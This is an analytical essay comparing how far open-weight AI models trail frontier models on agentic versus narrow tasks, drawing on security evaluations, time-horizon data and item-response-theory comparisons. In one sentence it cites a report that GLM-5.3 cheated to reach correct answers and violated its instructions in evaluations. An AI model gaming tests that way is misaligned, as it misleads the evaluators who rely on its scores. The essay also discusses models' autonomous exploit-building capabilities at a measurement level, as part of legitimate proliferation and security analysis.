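# Do agentic AI capabilities spread more slowly than narrow skills?

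## The claim and the argument behind it

When one developer's AI model shows a new ability, other developers' models usually show it some months later. Some observers think this delay is longer for agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task with tools and little supervision, than for narrow skills such as answering exam questions. They argue that building a good agent takes engineering know-how that nobody publishes, so rivals have to rediscover it. The delay matters because it is roughly the time that governments and security teams have to prepare before an ability reaches people whom no developer supervises. The reason for the delay also bears on whether it is most important to guard know-how, finished models or chips.

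As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest AI models on the market. Most of the followers are Chinese. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes a changing group of dozens of them, and the best do keep changing places. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, and scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, judged its coding ability comparable to that of the American leaders, but not its overall ability. By October, the research group Epoch AI ranked a model from a rival, Z.ai, as the top open model for computer security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about four months behind the leaders overall as of May, and six to seven months behind in security as of October. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*,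 thinks the gap could reach nine months as the United States tightens its controls on chips.

The frontier here is the best performance any model has reached by a given date. The lag is the time between when a leading model first reaches a level of performance and when a follower first does. As scaling01 points out, this measure is backward-looking. The time a follower will need to match today's best model is a forecast, and it can be quite different from the lag if the leaders have recently sped up.

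### What makes a task agentic

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), draws on two contrasting tests of computer security skills. The first is a set of 70 short problems, each of which tests a specific skill such as cryptography. The second is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a model has to complete a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the whole chain.

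Both tests are about security, but on the network the model has to work out what to do next, act through software tools, read the results and remember what it found many steps earlier. Forgetting one detail can make all the later steps fail. Agentic capability is the ability to carry out a long task like this, using tools and reacting to results over many steps with little human help. A narrow skill is an ability that a model shows on a short, self-contained task.

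Narrow tasks can still be hard. AISI rates eight of its 70 short problems as work for someone with more than ten years' experience. Models can also work at length on a short problem instead of answering in one shot. Each attempt may use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), compared with 100 million for a run on the network. A multiple-choice exam is much narrower than either task.

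Agentic and narrow tasks differ in degree. A task is more agentic when it is longer, requires more tool use, has steps that depend more on earlier results, and has less of its method specified in advance. People often measure this by the time a human would need for the task, which is convenient but captures only length. Because no natural line separates the two kinds of task, any comparison of their lags depends partly on which tests someone chooses to represent each kind.

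### What a model consists of

A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights. RAND, an American research organisation, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode the model's core capabilities. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and everyone else uses the model through a service.

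An agent needs both a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The harness can matter as much as the model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on their set of agentic tests but was not the better agent to work with. They attribute this to Anthropic's long effort on its harness.

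Compute is the amount of computation a developer can use for training, experiments and serving users, which depends on how many chips it has. Leading developers have far more of it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

Developers teach models agentic work largely by trial and error in training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. A follower can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of someone else's.

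### Three things that "spread" can mean

A capability spreads when more people can use a model, when more people hold its weights, or when more organisations can build one as capable. These happen at very different speeds.

Use spreads fastest. Once a developer offers a closed model to the public, every customer can use its abilities that day, including agentic ones. But the developer can still monitor what customers do, ban some of them, or withdraw the model.

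Anyone who holds the weights is free of that control. They can remove the safeguards and pass on copies that nobody can recall. They still need a harness and enough compute for long runs to get agentic work out of the model, but this is not much of a barrier. Using the developers' list prices, AISI estimated that one full run on its simulated network costs $46 with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

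Building an equal model takes longer than obtaining a copy of an existing one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), compares stealing a model's weights with stealing algorithmic insights, its term for the techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Stolen weights work at once, with no further research. Stolen insights produce nothing at first, but they can improve every model the thief trains afterwards if the thief has the compute, data and engineers to use them.

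The claim about agents concerns how quickly followers can build an equal model. Someone who already has the weights is not slowed down by lacking the know-how of the leader's engineers. Many of the strongest followers publish their models, so once one of them builds an equal model and releases it, everyone else can download it the same day. Proliferation therefore depends on the lag of the fastest follower willing to publish, even if the average follower is years behind.

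### Tacit knowledge and secret knowledge

Knowledge can go unpublished because it is secret or because it is tacit. Secret knowledge is knowledge that someone has written down, or could write down, but withholds. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not written down, or cannot, and it spreads mainly through practice and contact with people who have it.

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), an economics paper that builds on his work, stresses that instructions are never complete, so even someone who has all the written steps needs some tacit knowledge to carry them out. People acquire that knowledge by working alongside someone more experienced, so the expert's time limits how fast it spreads.

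An owner who decides to share a secret can do so in an afternoon, but tacit knowledge may take months of working side by side to pass on, even when the owner is entirely willing. According to *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for a knowledge-sharing system, most tacit knowledge in ordinary workplaces goes unshared because people are too busy to spell out what they know or rarely have the informal conversations in which it would come up.

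AI development has plenty of both secrets and tacit knowledge. Some of the most valuable insights are small and, if kept secret, hard to protect. Participants in a workshop for the RAND report thought an idea as compact as the attention mechanism, the core of the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. By contrast, a rival could conceivably get hold of the tens of thousands of lines of code in a custom training system and still not know which settings matter or what a failing run looks like in its first hours. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a single training recipe can exist at once as code, internal documents and knowledge in its developers' heads, so it may be partly secret and partly tacit.

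People who argue that agentic capabilities spread slowly often confuse secret knowledge with tacit knowledge. They assume that if nobody has published a method, nobody can copy it quickly, but that only follows if the knowledge is tacit. A secret lasts only until somebody talks, changes jobs or breaks into a server, or until a rival has the same idea.

### The argument in numbered premises

Put as strongly as possible, the argument goes like this:

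1. Followers trail the leaders for longer on agentic tasks than on narrow ones.
2. Tacit knowledge spreads slowly.
3. Agentic capability depends on tacit knowledge more than narrow skill does.
4. No other cause explains the longer lag, and followers have no route round the missing knowledge.

Therefore the leaders' advantage lasts longer in agents than in narrow skills.

Premise 1 can be tested by measurement. On AISI's tests, for instance, the best open-weight model was four months behind on the short problems and just under seven months behind on the simulated network, though AISI regards the network figure as weaker evidence. Premise 2 is a general claim about knowledge, which people made about laboratories and weapons programmes long before they applied it to AI.

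Premise 3 is about engineering. Exam questions come with answer keys, so a follower can collect many of them and train on them. For a long task, someone first has to build a realistic setting, decide what counts as success and work out why a run failed partway through. Much of that seems to take skill learned through practice, but this impression is weak evidence, and much of the work might turn out to be expensive without being hard to learn.

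The argument depends most on premise 4, and both halves of it have to be true. If a shortage of chips causes the longer lag, a follower that gets the chips will catch up, whatever its engineers know. The choice of tests can also make a lag look longer. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of eight to ten months on private tests, whose tasks developers cannot train on, and four to six months on public ones. Even if know-how is the cause, followers might hire people who have it, or do without it by distilling the finished model.

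Conversely, agents might depend heavily on tacit knowledge while the lag stays short, because agents are lucrative and followers put most of their effort into them. In that case, premises 2 and 3 would both be true but would not help predict who catches up when.

### Who holds parts of it, and who doubts it

Quite a few people accept premise 1. What is striking is how rarely they explain it by tacit knowledge.

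Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), an essay on the gap between Chinese and American models, relies mainly on adoption figures and users' reports. According to the essay, Chinese models are close to Western ones on short, single-turn tasks but will need another one to two years to catch up on complex, long-running coding work. It attributes the gap to training on real workflows inside products, data from users worldwide, and a complete chain from model to product. A company can have all of these without any special craft, and a rival with enough customers could build its own.

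Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* likewise describes the American lead in coding agents as large and not closing. But its explanation starts with chip shortages, which slow each round of trial and improvement. That supports premise 1 and undercuts premise 4.

Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, comes closer to the full argument in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. Lambert (2026) expects open models to struggle in newer kinds of agentic work such as accounting, law and healthcare, where training data is more private than computer code. Lambert admits that evidence on these areas is very limited, and also describes a way around the problem. Leading American labs pay enormous sums for new training environments, and followers later buy them at a steep discount instead of having to develop their own.

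People suspected that leading labs accumulate something money can't buy before today's agents existed. *Are AGI labs building up important intangibles*, a forum question posted soon after Google and Microsoft joined the race in large language models, asks how much the "special sauce" matters and whether a rich newcomer could catch up.

Others see a lag, but not one specific to agentic capabilities. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, the China analyst Kyle Chan estimated that Chinese models were several months or more behind in all areas, from mathematics to long agentic tasks.

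Cloutier and colleagues go further and reject premise 1. They compared open and closed models in three successive periods and found that the time followers took to catch up roughly halved with each period and was shortest for agents. Their remark that "Nothing stays secret forever" is about secrets and leaves open how long tacit knowledge would last. They also concede that they still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests. That is roughly what one would expect if the tests missed some of the craft. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* offers another counterexample in DeepSeek's V3.2, which nearly matched leading models from OpenAI and Google on complex reasoning and agentic tasks, probably with far less compute.

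Premise 4 has the most critics. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) starts from the idea that once someone has demonstrated a capability at the frontier, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, partly because hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) warned against attributing Chinese progress to distillation alone, because several other factors, including real innovation and the theft of trade secrets, matter at least as much.

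Epoch AI argues that compute is the main thing holding followers back and that know-how plays a smaller part. Rivals pick up each other's innovations, but they still spend more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they have a lot left to find out for themselves. Epoch AI also argues that distillation probably narrows the gap several times over, but that a follower still has to set up its own environments and run its own trial-and-error training.

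## How long followers take to catch up on each kind of task

If agentic capabilities spread more slowly, followers should take longer to catch up on agentic tests than on narrow ones. Checking this requires a definition of catching up that works for both kinds of test.

### Defining the lag

Pick a test and a score *s* on it. The lag at that score is

lag(*s*) = F(*s*) − L(*s*)

where L(*s*) is the date on which a leading model first scored at least *s*, and F(*s*) is the date on which a follower first did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and passed several levels on various tests. DeepSeek's R1 passed the same levels on 20 January 2025, so the lag at those levels is 4.3 months. *How far behind are open models?* collects about 110 such measurements from 17 tests, in most cases checking scores in steps of five percentage points.

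Each lag can be dated by its start or its end, and the choice affects what it measures. In the forward-looking version, the 4.3-month lag is dated September 2024 and measures how long rivals needed to match o1-preview. In the backward-looking version, it is dated January 2025 and measures how old the lead was when R1 closed it.

Forward-looking averages make followers look faster than they are if they leave out levels that followers haven't reached yet. Suppose the leaders passed ten levels in January, and by December followers had reached six of them, each after four months. The average of the completed lags is four months. But the other four lags are already eleven months long, so the true average is at least 6.8 months. The error is largest on tests where the leaders have recently jumped ahead, which in 2026 includes many agentic tests.

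The backward-looking version avoids this problem because it counts only leads that a follower has closed. But it can overstate a follower's lag, because a follower that passes several levels at once also closes old leads that earlier followers had not closed. On one test, this gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 model a lag of about ten months, although it was less than ten months behind the frontier.

Luck also lengthens the measured lag. The first model to pass a level has often scored a bit higher than it would on a rerun, and because most tests cover more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances to pass early by luck.

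### The same followers on short problems and on a network

AISI's July 2026 study provides the most direct evidence because it tested the same two followers on both kinds of task. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short security problems and compared average success rates. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. This held at all four levels of difficulty, from problems for technically minded beginners to problems for experts, so the lag did not grow as the short problems got harder. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

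AISI ran each model ten times on the simulated company network and averaged how many of the 32 steps it completed. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in security even when it was new. V4-Pro was therefore at least seven months behind the leaders. AISI reports broadly similar results on its other simulated networks.

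Both followers were at least two months further behind on the long task than on the short problems, as premise 1 predicts, but the result is coarse. GLM-5.2 matched one Opus model on the short problems and the previous Opus model on the network. Anthropic released those two models about ten weeks apart, and that gap accounts for the entire difference between GLM-5.2's lag of four months on the short problems and nearly seven on the network. When a lag is measured against only a few releases, it can only change in steps of that size.

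The definition of a match can shift the numbers as much. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reads AISI's results on the short problems as placing V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. If a follower must fully equal the older model to count as a match, V4-Pro's lag on the short problems could be up to eight months, and the contrast with the network would largely disappear.

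AISI trusts the network result less because it has far fewer networks than short problems. It also can't tell why a model gets stuck. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, either because the next step needed a security skill it didn't have or because it couldn't follow a long plan. Only the second would be a failure of agentic capability. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

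In earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI measured lags of six to ten months. It describes the newer range of four to seven months as a narrowing. The narrowing is clear for the short problems, but the network lag of just under seven months still falls within the older range, which AISI published without separating the two kinds of test. AISI also warns that these lags do not predict how long followers will need to match the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

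### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August. In the assessment, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same 32-step network on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

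Kimi K3 also completed the whole network in one of its ten runs. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it, in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). If catching up means finishing the network at least once in ten tries, the lag was only about three months, shorter than GLM-5.2's lag on the short problems. But one success in ten is thin evidence, because it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The best American models finished in six or seven runs out of ten, and Kimi K3 had not reached that level of reliability.

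UK AISI and CAISI tested how well models could find ways to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. At the highest level of severity, Kimi K3 succeeded on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20. No lag in months could be reported for that level in July, so any average of completed lags would have been biased by leaving out the level where the leaders were furthest ahead.

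Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also tested Kimi K3 on tasks of different lengths. One of its suites consists of multi-stage attacks in which a model has to keep track of several systems and recover from setbacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on this suite. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular's report, finds that Kimi K3 is the first open-weight model to do so, a lag of roughly four to six months. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages but never finished.

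Irregular concludes that the distance to the frontier on some long tasks "may be shrinking". But Kimi K3 solved nothing on a harder suite of open-ended research on real software, and Irregular thinks open models now lack reliability over long stretches of work more than they lack security knowledge. If so, followers mainly lack agentic capability, though they are acquiring it quickly. *on kimi k3 its capabilities and related discontents*, an essay published around the release, estimates that the model is at least four months behind the closed frontier overall, with a best guess of six. Kimi K3's lags on long security tasks are no longer than that, if a first success counts as catching up.

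By September, a follower was building complete exploits. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was strong at doing this on its own, as was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge, because it competes with Z.ai and had argued for restricting such models. But Epoch AI got a similar result in October, when GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working exploits for six releases. Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 also support the finding. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports successes on multistage attacks and, in separate evaluations, violations of the model's instructions.

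Epoch AI's security index, which combines results into a single score, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). That lag is somewhat longer than Anthropic's figure of five months, but the two need not conflict, since a model can share an ability with Mythos Preview and still score lower on the index.

Meanwhile, the leaders have moved on to a harder network, which AISI built with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on it every time, but two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all the runs they completed. AISI has so far reported results on it only for OpenAI's models, so the lag at this level is still unknown.

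### Outside computer security

Everything so far concerns one field, and AISI says its results can't be extended to other capabilities. The broadest measure is Epoch AI's general index, which combines many different tests. Epoch AI found an average lag of 3.5 months from January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a lot within that period, and in 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B briefly matched the best closed model. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months for January to May of that year. The half-month increase is well within the uncertainty of the earlier figure.

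Epoch AI's four months and AISI's four months measure different things. Suppose a leader releases model A in January and a clearly better model B in April, and a follower matches A in June. AISI would count from the release of A and report a lag of five months. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the frontier was not clearly better than the follower, just before B's release in April, so its lag in June is two months. It recalculates the lag every day, so the figure reaches four months by August if no follower has released anything better.

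Epoch AI also counts a follower as having caught up if the difference between the two scores could plausibly be noise, which shortens the estimated lag. If a follower had to score strictly higher, the 2026 lag would be six months. Epoch AI says its estimate may also be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading developers do not always release their best models.

Comparisons between Epoch AI's own figures are safer, though they cover different months. The lag is six to seven months on security and four on the general index, which would fit premise 1 if security work is more agentic than the average test. The premise fits badly with Epoch AI's finding that open models were about seven months behind on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that involves no long chain of actions. The test asks models to reason about the assembly of IKEA furniture from 60 photographs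 of three builds, and the best scores had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. When the leaders improve that quickly on any new kind of task, followers can fall months behind even if the task isn't agentic.

Other evaluators don't agree that security has the longer lag. In its tests, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 in security. That implies lags of about six months overall and four months in security, the reverse of Epoch AI's order. *How far behind are open models?* also compared categories and found the longest lag in reasoning. This may be because all three reasoning tests were private. The analysis treats its data as too sparse to support conclusions about categories.

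### Measuring agents by the length of their tasks

The best-known measure of agentic capability outside security is the time horizon, developed by METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people as they complete software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of one hour has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

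In June 2025 METR published results for six DeepSeek and Qwen models and concluded that the mid-2025 DeepSeek models were about as capable as the leading models of late 2024. It also published the underlying data, which can be used to calculate lags. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, had a time horizon of 27 minutes. The first leading model to reach that level was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 29 minutes, so R1 was three months behind. R1 also had a longer time horizon than o1-preview, which it had matched on other tests with a lag of 4.3 months. At that point, the best-known follower was no further behind on agentic tasks than on short questions.

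The updated R1 of May 2025 reached 31 minutes. OpenAI's o1 had passed that level in December 2024, so the lag was nearly six months. But METR's 95% interval for the updated R1 runs from 13 to 64 minutes. If the leaders' scores are taken as exact, the lag could be anywhere from one and a half to eleven months. The real uncertainty may be smaller, because the models attempted largely the same tasks and so probably share some of the error. Even so, a small change in one score can change the lag a lot. DeepSeek-V3 comes out three and a half months behind, but it would be six months behind if an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 15 seconds more.

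METR also spent only about a day getting good performance out of each model, less than it had spent on some leading models. A better harness might have shortened the lags.

There is much less evidence for later models. METR added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* gives its time horizon as 58 minutes, slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 54 minutes. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April 2025, so the lag was almost seven months. The gap in agentic work therefore appears to have widened from three months to between six and seven. But Kimi K2 Thinking also falls between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on Epoch AI's general index, so its agentic work was not unusually weak for its overall level.

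The updated R1, by contrast, ties with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the general index but is a much weaker agent, with a time horizon little more than half as long. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have been unusually good at agentic work for its overall level, because the updated R1 is only slightly behind o1 on both measures.

METR seems to have no results for the followers that matter most now. The update log of its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists eight additions between January and May 2026, all of them closed models. METR says that its capacity is limited and that the list is not a complete record. Its tasks are also becoming too easy for the leading models. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, a warning it added with its result for Mythos Preview. Even if METR tested every new open model, it might not be able to measure how far they trail the leaders.

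Nathan Lambert expected open models to struggle in areas such as accounting. *DAYJOB*, a set of long agentic tasks from Surge AI, which sells training data, includes one on tax. GLM-5.3 scored 21.4%, almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 22% and higher than Claude Sonnet 5 at 16.9%. Neither Sol nor Sonnet 5 is its maker's strongest model, and the scores can't be converted into months of lag. Still, they suggest that a large, general weakness in agentic office work is unlikely. Other followers did much worse, with 13.4% for Kimi K3, 6.9% for V4-Pro and zero for Mistral Large 3, so the fastest follower's lag can be short even when most others are far behind.

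### The lags side by side

The lags below range from about three months to more than seven for agentic tasks, and from four months to about seven for narrow ones. These ranges overlap too much to establish premise 1 as a general rule. Its best support is AISI's comparison, in which the same two models were further behind on the longer task. This is decent evidence that the lags differed by two or three months in computer security in the first half of 2026. The sources measure lags differently, so it is best to compare rows from the same source.

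| Kind of task | Test | Follower or period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Short security problems (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 |
| Narrow | Short security problems (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | 5 |
| Narrow | Furniture assembly from photographs (Epoch AI) | Open models, September 2026 | About 7 |
| Mixed | General index (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 |
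| Mixed | General index (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 without ties |
| Mixed | Security index (Barry) | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Agentic | Simulated network, average progress (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Just under 7 |
| Agentic | Simulated network, average progress (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | At least 7 |
| Agentic | Simulated network, first full completion (UK AISI and CAISI) | Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 3 |
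| Agentic | Multi-stage attacks, first success (Irregular) | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Roughly 4 to 6 |
| Agentic | Building complete exploits (Fasano and colleagues) | GLM-5.3, September 2026 | About 5 |
| Agentic | Length of software tasks (METR) | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 3 |
| Agentic | Length of software tasks (METR) | Updated DeepSeek R1, May 2025 | Nearly 6 |
| Agentic | Length of software tasks (METR) | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Almost 7 |

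## Whether the difference comes from agency or from the tests

In AISI's comparison, the same two followers were four and five months behind on short security problems but about seven months behind on a simulated network. The network requires more agentic capability, but tests also differ in whether they are public or held-out (private), and some have become so easy that every leading model scores close to 100%. If differences like these produce the longer lag, premise 1 reflects which tests people use and has little to do with agents.

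The choice of tests can change a lag by that much. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's (2026) tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months older. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a composite index and put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November.

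### Two American evaluations

CAISI gave V4 Pro nine tests in April 2026. CAISI had committed to these tests beforehand, so it could not pick them to suit the results. Three involve agentic work. In CTF-Archive, a model has to try to solve 285 difficult security puzzles. In PortBench it has to rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, and in SWE-bench Verified it has to fix real faults in open-source software. The other six are made up of science questions, mathematics problems and, in ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles. Only PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are held-out tests.

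CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench, the test of 41 known browser flaws that CAISI and UK AISI also used on Kimi K3. The table gives the scores in per cent. CAISI published the V4 Pro scores as whole numbers in May, and the GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview scores to one decimal place in July.

| Test | Kind of task | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
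|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive | Agentic | Public | 71 | 65.6 | 32 | 39.3 |
| PortBench | Agentic | Held-out | 78 | 80.1 | 44 | 41.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Agentic | Public | 81 | 89.6 | 74 | 75.3 |
| ExploitBench | Agentic | Public | 40.7 | 57.2 | – | 21.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Narrow | Held-out | 79 | – | 46 | – |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Narrow | Public | 96 | 92.9 | 90 | 91.4 |
| FrontierScience | Narrow | Public | 79 | 83.0 | 74 | 74.5 |
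| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Narrow | Public | 100 | 99.5 | 97 | 98.6 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Narrow | Public | 96 | 97.7 | 96 | 95.5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Narrow | Public | 99 | 95.0 | 96 | 97.8 |

To combine such results into one number, CAISI uses a method from human exams called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

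p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models, giving equal weight to each field. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task should be about 14 times as high.

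### Agentic against narrow, or public against held-out

The same formula gives a way to compare gaps on different tests. Rearranged, it becomes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty δ cancels, so the difference between their log-odds is the difference between their abilities. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro scored 44%, which gives a gap of ln(0.78/0.22) − ln(0.44/0.56) = 1.51. If V4 Pro were especially weak at agentic tasks, such gaps should be large on the agentic tests and small on the narrow ones.

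| Test | Kind of task | Questions | GPT-5.5's advantage over V4 Pro | Mythos Preview's advantage over V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive | Agentic | Public | 1.65 | 1.40 |
| PortBench | Agentic | Held-out | 1.51 | 1.64 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Narrow | Held-out | 1.49 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | Narrow | Public | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Agentic | Public | 0.40 | 1.13 |
| FrontierScience | Narrow | Public | 0.28 | 0.57 |

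Measured against GPT-5.5, the gaps on agentic tests aren't consistently larger than those on narrow tests. ARC-AGI-2 involves no long chain of actions, yet its gap is about as large as PortBench's. SWE-bench Verified is agentic and has one of the smallest gaps. Sorting the tests into public and held-out works about as well as sorting them into agentic and narrow. Both held-out tests have large gaps, and the main exception is CTF-Archive, which is public but also has a large gap. None of these three tests, CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, appears in DeepSeek's own technical report. A developer may give little attention to a test that few people watch, even if anyone can download it.

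The results differ when GPT-5.5 is replaced with Mythos Preview, which appeared in the same month. Mythos Preview's advantage is above 1.1 on all three agentic tests and below 0.6 on both narrow ones. The use of public questions can't explain this difference, because two of those agentic tests are public too. Mythos Preview also has an advantage of 1.59 over GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, another public agentic test. But CAISI reports no Mythos Preview result for ARC-AGI-2, the test that fits the agentic explanation worst.

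CAISI's late-2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking used only public tests, so it is another chance to look at agency separately. GPT-5 beat Kimi by 73.5% to 40% on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, but only by 89.8% to 89.3% on a broad test of knowledge. In log-odds, GPT-5's advantage was 1.43, 0.63 and 0.28 on the three agentic tests. On the five short-answer tests, it ranged from 0.75 down to −0.19, with Kimi ahead on one. The agentic gaps were therefore larger on average, but the two ranges overlapped a lot.

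All these comparisons rest on a handful of tests, and some of the scores are shaky:

- CAISI estimated V4 Pro's result on CTF-Archive from a subset of the puzzles.
- PortBench awards partial credit for the share of hidden checks that a program passes, so its 44% isn't really a probability of success.
- With the decimals that CAISI published in July, GPT-5.5's advantage on GPQA Diamond falls from 0.98 to 0.81.
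- CTF-Archive may not belong among the agentic tests at all. It resembles the short security problems that AISI uses as its narrow test, and moving it to the narrow group would weaken the case for agency in both columns.

Averaging over tasks of different difficulty also shrinks the gaps between models, by different amounts on different tests. Suppose two models have abilities of 2 and 0, and half the tasks on a test have a difficulty of −3 and half a difficulty of 3. Both models solve nearly all of the easy tasks and fail most of the hard ones. Their average scores are 63% and 50%, a gap of 0.54 in log-odds rather than 2. This may be why GPT-5.5's overall lead on CAISI's scale, about 2.65 in log-odds, exceeds its lead on every test in the second table. A small gap on SWE-bench Verified could therefore mean that V4 Pro is a good agent, or that many of the test's tasks are easy or impossible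 for both models.

### Lags on 17 tests

*How far behind are open models?* (Ihle, May 2026) avoids some of these problems by measuring lags in months. Across 17 tests, it found lags of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Only one of the eight private tests, METR's time horizon, is clearly a test of long agentic work. The others cover mathematics, reasoning, long texts and unusual machine-learning problems. Followers can therefore be far behind on private tests for reasons unrelated to agents.

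The analysis suggests that developers of open models fail to remove all the test questions from their training data, tune their models to do well on well-known tests, or both. Either would let a follower reach a given score before it has the ability the score is supposed to measure, which would shorten its lag on public tests. If most narrow tests are public and most agentic ones are private, followers will seem to catch up more slowly on agentic work even if they don't. Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, presumes that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, but thinks it would be naive to explain their success that way.

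The difference in lag between private and public tests may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and has access to most of its problems. Testing a closed model on ARC-AGI sends the questions to the company that runs it. Any advantage from this exposure goes to the leaders, so it would lengthen the lag on private tests. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions from leaking, and bugs there can lower those models' scores.

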